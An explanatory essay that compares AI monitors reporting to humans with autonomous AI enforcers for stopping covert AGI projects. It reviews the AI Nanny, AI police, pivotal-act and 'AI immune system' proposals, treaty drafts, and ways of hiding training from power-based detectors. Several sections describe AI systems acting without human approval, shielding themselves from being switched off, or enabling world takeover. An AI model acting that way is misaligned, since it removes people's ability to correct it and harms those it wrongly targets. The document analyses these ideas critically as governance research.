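# AI monitors that report to humans and AI systems that enforce by themselves: two ways to stop covert AGI projects

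## The two designs and the steps from detecting a project to stopping it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Several groups fear that an AGI nobody can control would endanger people everywhere, so they have proposed that governments forbid or limit its development by treaty. Enforcing such a treaty would require finding and stopping projects that break it, and AI systems could help with both. In a detection-only design, an AI monitor searches chip records, power use, satellite images and reports for signs of forbidden work. It sends suspected violations to humans, who decide how to respond and then act. Under autonomous enforcement, the AI system decides that a project is forbidden and acts to stop it without a human approving the case.

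Most treaty proposals work by controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a strict cap on a single training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The paper sorts the measures for catching violators into about thirty kinds but leaves open what should trigger a response once a violation is found, which is where the two designs differ.

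### One building, two responses

Suppose such a treaty is in force and every member state has declared its large data centres. A satellite image then shows a new building of about 2,000 square metres that no state has declared, with tall cooling towers beside it. Electricity records show a load of 10 megawatts that hardly changes between noon and midnight. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute. The towers look odd on a building this small because, as Koopmanschap and Barten report, 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. The flat load is weaker evidence because cryptocurrency mines draw power in much the same way, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States alone.

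Under the detection-only design, the AI monitor sends the treaty's inspectors the images, the load curve and its estimate of the odds that the building houses a covert AGI project. The inspectors check the file and ask the host government about the building, and the government says it is a cryptocurrency mine. The inspectors request a visit. The government stalls, and the member states argue about whether to press it. Eventually the member states impose sanctions, drop the matter, or get inspectors inside, who find racks of undeclared AI chips. Each stage lets an innocent owner explain but also gives a guilty one more time to train its AI.

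Under autonomous enforcement, the AI system starts from the same images and load curve, concludes that the site is training a forbidden model, and stops the training. It might withdraw the licences that the chips need to run, cut the electricity, or break into the site's computers and disable them. The owner first learns of the accusation when the machines shut down. If the building actually housed a cryptocurrency mine, the owner has to argue for restoration after the loss.

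### Sense, classify, decide, act

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that a machine can take over from people into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For a treaty, the corresponding steps are sense, classify, decide and act. Both designs give sensing and classifying to the machine, but they differ in whether humans or the machine make the decision.

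Sensing means gathering the raw signs of a project. Besides satellite images and power records, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists documents from data-centre suppliers, security cameras, inspections of suspect sites, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, which nuclear inspectors already do. Larger sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly findable if nobody is hiding them. A site with 1,000 has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. They cannot rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 would stay hidden if their owners concealed them. This limit applies equally to both designs, since an enforcer cannot stop a project that its sensors have missed.

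Classifying means judging what the signs indicate. One method uses the site's power draw, which rises and falls during training as thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this pattern through a meter outside the operator's control. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, it caught 87% of runs that used the best hiding strategy they found, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that strategy also required 93–267% more compute for the same result.

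These numbers are much better suited to raising a suspicion than to justifying punishment. If the 0.1% rate held for each site each day, a monitor watching 1,000 innocent data centres would accuse about one of them every day. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the meter detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so any load with a similar cycle will set it off. They had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Someone also has to install the meter, so the site must already be known. In the example, the meter would help only after the satellite image had identified the building.

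*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an AI system could examine a company's or an army's secrets and disclose only whether the rules had been kept. Human analysts cannot easily offer this. The paper calls the approach under-explored and warns that it depends on favourable developments in AI capabilities and safety. So even a detection-only design requires rival states to trust an AI's judgement, though only about what it reports.

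Deciding means judging whether the evidence is strong enough to act on and what response the violation deserves, which a classifier does not do. Even a real violation may be too small to matter. Arms-control practice has long kept both judgments separate from detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures in time.

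Acting is the step that stops a project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two versions of this step in the literature. In one, governments impose sanctions or take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, states hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The second version uses fast machinery to act but leaves the decision to a human government, so acting quickly does not by itself require autonomous enforcement.

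### The designs in between

We can compare the main designs by the human's role in each, using three terms from writing on automated weapons. A human is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act on a case until the person approves, *on the loop* if the machine acts unless the person intervenes, and *out of the loop* if the person has no chance to intervene.

| Design | Who decides the case | Who acts | Place of humans |
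|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | Humans | Humans | In the loop |
| Report with a recommendation | Humans, who start from the machine's proposal | Humans, or the machine after approval | In the loop |
| Act unless vetoed | The machine, unless humans cancel in time | The machine | On the loop |
| Pre-authorised rule | Humans, in advance and for all cases; the machine checks the conditions | The machine | On the loop if there is a veto window, otherwise out of it |
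| Act with no way to stop it | The machine | The machine | Out of the loop |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which states take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI work. The treaty belongs with the designs that keep humans in the loop. The "AI Nanny", a proposed guardian AI that would hold back other AGI projects, belongs near the bottom of the table.

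Autonomous enforcement begins with the act-unless-vetoed design, because the system acts if no human objects. The veto's usefulness depends on the length of the veto window, which is the time humans have to cancel a response before it takes effect, and on what they know during that time. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a human-factors standard from the US aviation regulator, states that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. A duty officer who gets only a site number and a short countdown can formally veto a response but can't judge whether to. If the officer has a week, the evidence file and a telephone line to the owner, the design comes close to having a human in the loop.

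The pre-authorised rule is the hardest of these to classify, because its classification depends on the condition that humans write into it. A system told to suspend any chip whose licence has expired only has to compare dates. If the rule is instead to suspend any chip that is helping to train a forbidden model, the system must decide whether a violation has occurred, which in practice makes it an autonomous enforcer, whatever the treaty calls it. Simple conditions are easier to audit but also easier to evade. Building rules into chips may also make an agreement less stable. A state that has secretly learned to break the rules can race ahead while its rivals are still working out how to lift the restrictions on their own chips. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leans towards agreements that only verify what the chips do.

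### Why limits on AGI raise the question

Under most agreements, if one state cheats, the others have time to retaliate. Finke assumes that the important risks of AI development fall on all of humanity, including people in states that develop no AI. If so, and if one project can do irreversible harm, sanctions imposed after the harm are worthless, and a treaty that stops nine out of ten covert projects may still fail. The case for an automatic enforcer depends almost entirely on these two assumptions. Someone who thinks the world could bring a single rogue AGI under control has far less reason to want such an enforcer.

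The fear also produced the idea of a pivotal act, a single decisive action, usually taken with a powerful AI, that ends the danger of others building an unsafe AGI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Its candidates include a limited AGI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising. It lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. The most ambitious form of autonomous enforcement would be a pivotal act that never stops. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a worry from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that also applies to such a system, that anything powerful enough to prevent every other AGI is too powerful for weakness to keep it safe.

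How fast an enforcer must be depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs from the start of forbidden work to a result that can no longer be stopped. Write D for the delay before anyone detects the work, L for the delay between detection and an effective response, and T for breakout time. The treaty can stop the project only if

D + L < T.

Gan quantifies a version of this condition. In Gan's model, two countries pause, one of them six months behind the other, and the follower then advances in secret. T is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. It is 12 months at the start of the pause, but both countries keep doubling their compute every six months during the pause, so T falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. A monitor that takes ten months to notice the cheating would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.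 If the follower had as much compute as the leader, T would be 4.4 months at the start.

The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, and being overtaken is not the same as disaster. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first. The scale of the numbers is still informative. With 5.74 months available, a monitor that takes five months to detect the work leaves about three weeks for the response, which is little for diplomacy. One that takes a month leaves more than four and a half months. Earlier detection therefore saves the same time as removing human approval, without giving a machine any power to punish. If a violator has to build a data centre first, the available time may start with construction. Finke gives about four months for the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far, so a monitor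 that detects the cooling towers going up would provide that much more warning.

A covert project has to succeed as well as stay hidden. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a negotiated delay of superintelligence. *AI 2040* puts the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough at less than 10% in that scenario. Whether that chance is low depends on what one successful project would do.

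### Five yardsticks

A design's speed is measured by the time from the first sign of a project to when the project stops. That time matters only relative to breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to build AGI. If the violator needs a year, an enforcer that acts in a second has no useful advantage over a committee that acts in a week.

Legitimacy concerns whether the people and states subject to a decision accept that whoever made it had the right to make it. It depends partly on who consented to the arrangement and partly on procedure. The owner of the building in the example would want to know the accusation, see the reasons and have somewhere to appeal.

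A design also needs a way to correct false alarms, which accuse innocent sites, and misses, which leave real projects running. The main issue with false alarms is how many the design catches before it acts and how much of the harm it can undo afterwards. Suspending a chip's licence is reversible enforcement because someone can easily restore the licence, but destroying the building is irreversible. To correct misses, a design needs a second way to discover projects, such as a whistleblower whom someone will listen to even though the monitor found nothing.

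Resistance to political paralysis is the chance that a response happens even when powerful states oppose it. This differs from speed, because a council that can vote within a day may still never vote if the suspect is a member's ally or everyone fears a dispute. In that case, L in the inequality has no upper limit, and earlier detection does not help.

The last criterion is danger from the enforcer, meaning the harm that the enforcing system, or whoever controls or hacks it, could do with the powers the treaty gives it. An AI that can shut down any data centre could shut down a rival's economy. At worst, it could cause lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that is practically impossible to change. This criterion conflicts directly with resistance to paralysis, because a system that no government can block is also one that no government can stop when it is wrong.

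Nobody has tested either design against a covert AGI project, because neither has been built. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), presenting a conference version of the draft treaty, believe the treaty would be technically sufficient today but say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from written proposals and treaty drafts, formal models, the record of nuclear warning systems and arms inspectors, chip engineering, experiments on people and on AI systems, automated enforcement already used for other purposes, and law and public opinion. Each resembles the real problem only in part. For instance, the officers who watched for nuclear missiles had minutes to judge a warning, while a treaty body investigating the building with the cooling towers might have months.

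## Proposals for an AI that stops other AGI projects by itself

Most proposals for autonomous enforcement are older than the treaty drafts. Their writers mostly doubted that governments would agree on a limit in time, and asked what a powerful AI could do to hold back other AGI projects. The proposals offer only arguments. These can show which assumptions lead to proposing an enforcer and which details nobody has worked out, but not that an enforcer would work.

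### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests building an AGI that keeps the planet under control. This "AI Nanny" would delay the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines advance so fast that nobody can predict or steer the outcome. The delay would give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they want.

The nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considers only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would also control a large force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its builders would give it an explicit set of goals, and it would take whatever actions it calculated would serve them best. The goals include:

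- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods
- a duty to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand
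- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

The nanny's power to stop AGI projects comes from its duty to prevent threatening technologies. That duty is much wider than a ban on AGI, since it would also cover a device for switching the nanny off. The last two goals are meant to protect people from the nanny's mistakes, but both leave the judgement to the nanny. Nobody votes on its actions. Instead, it predicts what a large majority would oppose, so a small country that disagrees with the majority has no protection. It has to listen to critics but doesn't have to obey them. Humans therefore don't control its decisions, and after the 200 years, control passes to another machine.

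Four of Goertzel's five premises are claims of fact, each of which he thinks is likely but not certain: nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; humans become less and less able to monitor what others are developing and to head off disasters; and a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

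The premise about monitoring is a good reason to let machines sense and classify, but letting them decide requires a further argument. Goertzel's only one is that government regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. He never considers a nanny that only reports to humans. The claim that a nanny is easier to build has drawn the most direct criticism. According to the entry *Nanny AI* on the discussion site LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that building a safe nanny requires solving most of the problems of building a fully safe AI. Goertzel loosened the fifth premise in the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

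Goertzel answers a long list of objections. One is that a nanny would need a world government. He replies that it "sort of" would. Either one party would install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He finds both routes conceivable. Another objection is that the developers might secretly programme the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel thinks they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But innocent developers would face the same suspicion, so the threat gives developers little reason to stay honest. He also suggests an open and democratic international project, which is more promising, though he doesn't describe how it would work.

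The proposal is weakest on correcting errors. Goertzel admits that nobody can specify the nanny's goals precisely and that it might misread even the instruction to keep an open mind. He would want people to get a feel for the nanny before giving it much power, but he describes no trial stage. He answers only "Oops" to an objector who asks what happens if somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

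He doesn't present any of this as a finished plan. The 200-year period is arbitrary, and he suggests launching the nanny again if nobody has solved the hard problems by then. He says the idea irritates him, and he asks readers for a less odious but still moderately realistic alternative.

### Turchin's AI police

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, accepts the need for a global enforcer but thinks Goertzel's version is too intelligent to control, because a superintelligent nanny would bring back every problem of controlling a superintelligence. He would instead use narrow AI, systems that are strong at particular tasks and draw their power from huge amounts of data. These "AI police" would run a worldwide surveillance state, predict who was about to do something dangerous, and stop them. He sees China's use of AI against ordinary crime as a limited forerunner.

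Turchin expects the police to get jurisdiction through a takeover. The secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency (NSA) or its Chinese counterpart, would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. For example, its AI might find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes that disable them. The superpower could then force its rivals to give in and accept inspections, perhaps after demonstrating that it could disarm them. Turchin thinks this could be "an almost peaceful world takeover" and calls the whole plan "dangerous but realistic".

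His own caveats make the proposal look less realistic. He thinks the lead might last no more than a year, and that a smaller lead would make the takeover riskier and possibly more violent. A superpower might not know it was ahead, because its rivals would conceal their capabilities, so it would need very invasive surveillance before it could safely act. It is also doubtful that a secret service would be ahead in AI. In the forum discussion of *Narrow AI Nanny*, a reader who had worked in cryptography estimated that the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in that field but saw no reason to think it had a similar lead in AI.

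Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of AI nanny and place the AI police on the third. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, and the highest is Goertzel's design, which they class as a superintelligence. They also consider a version in which many AIs watch one another and together contain any that starts to grow without limit, which would avoid giving all the power to one machine. They don't know whether such a balance would hold, turn into a war between AIs, or end with one AI as dictator.

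The article acknowledges that if an AI built in the United States stopped a project in China, that could be an act of war, and that a rival that saw such an AI being built might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to prevent its completion. The enforcer is meant to save time, but building it could therefore start a war. The article doesn't explain how the enforcer would tell a forbidden self-improving AI from an ordinary one, or where a wrongly accused laboratory could complain.

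### What Yudkowsky meant by burning all GPUs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", meaning to destroy the world's graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that this would stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later, whereas using a language model to improve public debate would not.

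Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who wrote *Pivotal outcomes*, wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky was recommending that an AGI burn GPUs. Yudkowsky's original essay makes it fairly clear that he wasn't. He writes that he doesn't advocate burning GPUs and doesn't think anyone would want to use a powerful AGI that way. In his view, tiny machines would have to hunt for chips all over a complicated world, and making an AI do that safely would be needlessly difficult. He chose the example because it slightly overstates the power that a pivotal act needs. But he believes that some act of roughly that power is necessary, and that every one he knows of is far outside what is politically acceptable.

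The example is incomplete even as an illustration. Factories could replace the chips, so the AI would have to keep destroying them or prevent anyone from making more. It would then be a permanent enforcer instead of carrying out a single act, and the example doesn't specify who would supervise it or when it would stop.

### Critch's objection to a single team

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) disputes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. The conclusion then no longer follows, because somebody else could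 stop the other projects. He expects a laboratory to develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to hack, sabotage or threaten its rivals has to hire people willing to do such things. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own staff will trust each other less as the team grows. When employees leave, word of the plan gets out, and the rivals become frightened and race harder. If the team does get a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch supports these predictions with reasoning about how organisations behave and gives no historical cases. Much of the argument about fear would also apply to an enforcer run by a treaty body,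 at least for states that had not joined.

Critch wants humanity to develop tools that can quickly disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He insists only that AGI developers not build these tools.

His second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of emitters stands ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. The emitters do this with electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that disable electronics. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He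 thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because no single group alarms everybody else by planning to change the world alone. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the network would be enough, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

The immune system Critch describes is autonomous enforcement. The emitters respond to what a computer *appears* to be doing, and no person approves each case. Critch distributes the power to build the network among many institutions, but once it is built, a machine decides when to fire, as in Goertzel's proposal. His disagreement with the supporters of pivotal acts is therefore at least as much about who may authorise an enforcer as about whether a machine should act alone.

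### The replies from Yudkowsky and Bensinger

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether it would send drones to kill leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

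Calling the network a "dictatorship" assumes that a single authority would control it. Critch denies this, since many governments could each run the emitters on their own territory. The question about countries that refuse is much harder to answer. A government can consent only for itself, and anyone planning a covert project would look for a country without emitters. The network would then either fail to cover the places where covert projects were most likely or have to fire across a border.

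Yudkowsky had also dismissed Critch's earlier suggestion that humanity build hardware-disabling tools. He argued that governments hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and he thought such a ban should be vastly simpler. Another critic who had made the same comparison partly retracted it about a year later, writing in the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though a ban still looked unlikely.

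Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger objected to ruling out single acts in advance. He was willing to choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed, but he worried that extra steps and participants would hide a plan's flaws and slow it down. He also distinguished between doing less harm directly and making the world safer overall. His example was the US medicines regulator, which blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the potential harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project might do no damage itself and still fail to protect the world from a reckless one.

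How much weight this deserves depends on Bensinger's forecast. He expects that once a group knows how to build AGI, some AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process is completed first. Someone who expects more time can take Critch's slower route.

Bensinger's preferred example is less destructive than burning GPUs. An AGI would help build fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers' brains. Thousands of these copies would watch AGI projects and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. If this worked, it would combine something like human judgement with machine speed. He doesn't explain who would choose the people to be copied, or who could overrule the copies.

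### What would make the machine act

Each proposal gives the machine a different target and a different source of authority.

| Proposal | Who would authorise it | What it would act against |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | One party acting alone, or the most powerful governments together | Any technology that threatens the nanny's goals |
| Turchin's AI police | A nuclear superpower | Unauthorised AIs and the people expected to build them |
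| Yudkowsky's GPU example | Whoever controls the first sufficiently powerful AGI | Every GPU |
| Critch's immune system | Many states and companies, each for its own part | Equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents |

Burning every GPU is the only one of these rules that doesn't require the AI to judge what a computer is being used for, because it would destroy innocent owners' GPUs along with everyone else's. Neither Goertzel nor Critch states how certain the AI would have to be before it acted. If the undeclared building with the cooling towers were a cryptocurrency mine within range of Critch's emitters, and its flat power load looked suspicious enough, a pulse could ruin the owner's computers. That damage would be far harder to reverse than a suspended licence.

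The readers who pressed Critch on these details mostly treated the problem as one of computer security. One of them laid out four possibilities in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. An imprecise detector would either shut down computers everywhere or let a rogue AI through, depending on how readily it fired. A precise detector that nobody updated would still have to recognise future AI systems. Updates would keep it current, but each one would give an attacker another way in.

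Another commenter, writing as anonymousaisafety, asked how often the system would fire by mistake, and whether one based in the United States would attack a computer in China or Russia. The commenter then sketched a more secure design. Many computers would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only a fixed form of alert to a central computer cut off from the wider network. If the system could respond with something like a missile, people would review each alert and the traffic that caused it before the system acted.

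With that review added, the immune system no longer enforces by itself. An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers might still forge an alert about any place they chose, and the reviewers might not notice. The commenter also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour that a detector could look for. Without such a description, nobody can estimate how often the system would flag the wrong computer or miss the right one, and the commenter thought that high enough error rates could make it not worth building.

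## Treaty drafts in which states decide what to do about a violation

Neither Goertzel nor Critch explained who would check an accusation before the machine acted on it. Treaty drafts cover this in much more detail because they leave the response to governments. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published in November 2025. A conference version followed in July 2026. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, by halting progress before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research.

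### What counts as a violation

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start, the developer's government must report it, with its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

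A second set of rules covers the chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep them in a declared, monitored site. Governments have 120 days to find such clusters and bring them under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stays under the limit can't practically carry out a banned run.

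The chip rules make a violation much easier to prove. If inspectors find racks of AI chips in an undeclared building, that is a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Nobody has to prove intent either, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. So a monitor that can't tell training from other work is still useful if it can direct inspectors to the right building.

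### From suspicion to response

Suppose the building is in a member state other than the United States or China. The suspicion would probably come from a national intelligence agency, because the MIRI draft relies mainly on members' agencies. The United States and China each run a separate verification effort. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the chip registers, coordinates inspections and collects reports from agencies and whistleblowers, and it must pass everything it receives to both countries. It has no intelligence service. According to the draft, creating one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch each other.

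Much of the search for chips is ordinary detective work. Officials would go through sales records, interview technicians, pose as chip dealers to catch smugglers, and visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Under the drafters' timetable, clusters above 10,000 H100s would be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The drafters think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and sales records won't reveal all of them.

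Any member can then raise its concern with the host government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the member that raised the concern can take it to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.

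The Council can order a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. A member can also request one without going through the dispute procedure. Once the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

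If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside the building about six days after the first complaint. Breakout takes several months in Gan's model, so a week's delay would matter very little. It would matter more if the danger lay in a single quick training run. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, before the host has to acknowledge the complaint. But the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so a run that just crosses it wouldn't yet be a catastrophe. The bigger uncertainty is how long the Council would take to decide, since it has no deadline.

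If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Article XII lets any single member take such action without the Council's recommendation if there is "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the member should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The draft doesn't define credible evidence, so in practice one government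 and its intelligence agencies could decide by themselves whether the evidence is credible.

### If the United States and China disagree

The Council acts only by consensus, and the MIRI draft does not bar members from taking part in cases about themselves. If the building were in China, China could block an inspection requested by the United States, as well as a finding that it had broken the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator, but it is hard to see how a council of two could be neutral when one member is the accused. The same problem would arise if the building belonged to a close ally of either country.

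The United States would then have to drop the matter, keep pressing by other means, or act alone under Article XII. The draft therefore allows a response to a violation even when states are deadlocked, but that response is force used by one state against another. The later review is a weak check on that force, because the United States could veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate covers only "measured" actions, and a government that had lost a data centre to a missile would decide for itself whether the strike was measured.

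At declared sites, by contrast, disagreement can stop a new run, because either country can block a medium-sized one by withholding its inspector's approval. If the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing, their owner has to switch them off, though either Council member can veto the body's decision. The consensus rule is weakest against covert projects, because an undeclared building keeps running while the countries disagree about it.

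### Where AI appears in the draft

The MIRI draft sets controls on AI, and none of its articles gives an AI system the job of searching for violations, judging evidence or choosing a response. At declared sites, verification relies on inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, and staff who rerun samples of the declared computations. Some verification might be automated, particularly at sensitive military sites, but the draft doesn't assign that work to AI.

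The most automatic element is an optional remote switch in the chips. The Council could use it if nobody could verify compliance, but humans would still decide when. In their notes on withdrawal, the drafters mention two stronger measures left out of the articles. Under one, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's chip clusters. Under the other, new chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Either measure would largely reverse the effect of a disagreement, because one government could stop the chips by itself.

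The draft is therefore a detection-only scheme in which people do most of the detecting. An AI monitor would fit most easily into the technical body's information division, which already receives the chip registers, satellite evidence and tips. The monitor might find the building sooner, but it wouldn't change how anyone on the Council voted.

False alarms could also use up the inspections. If there were one a day, as in the earlier example, and each led to a challenge inspection in the same country, the year's 20 inspections would be gone in under three weeks. Somebody would have to check the alarms before anyone requested an inspection, and the draft doesn't describe how.

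### A larger council and an older treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its steps for inspections, disputes and Protective Actions are almost the same as in the MIRI draft, but its Executive Council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and the member states elect the other ten. A majority of eight can order an inspection, so the accused state can't block it alone. A majority could also rule that a strike was unjustified, even if the state that carried it out objected.

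On paper, this would make it harder for one state to block the Council. A powerful state could still keep inspectors out, and the other members would again have to choose between pressure and force. The larger council also requires states to give up more control. The notes to If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that governments might not want to give an international body this much authority, or might suspect that its strongest members control it. The notes suggest starting with only the United States and China instead, which is how the MIRI draft is organised.

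An older draft leaves most of these choices open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires governments to regulate those above 10^21. States must investigate credible threats and report suspected projects to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The draft leaves independent inspections and an enforcement agency to later negotiations. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, with no deadlines.

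Unlike the other two drafts, Miotti's requires every state to prepare emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development. The draft's example is stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. It doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would stop the run, so a government could meet the duty with an automatic cut-off, authorised in advance, within its own borders. Such a cut-off would work against a reckless company but not against a government that was itself hiding a project.

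### The drafters' doubts

The drafters concede that the political will is missing, but MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until that suddenly changes, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

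That is a reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show that the political will would last. Under a detection-only design, governments need that will when they sign the treaty and again whenever they have to act on a finding.

Better monitoring doesn't help against a state that builds superintelligence openly. The draft relies on export controls to keep chips from states outside the agreement, and on pressure or force if those controls fail. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The drafters cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

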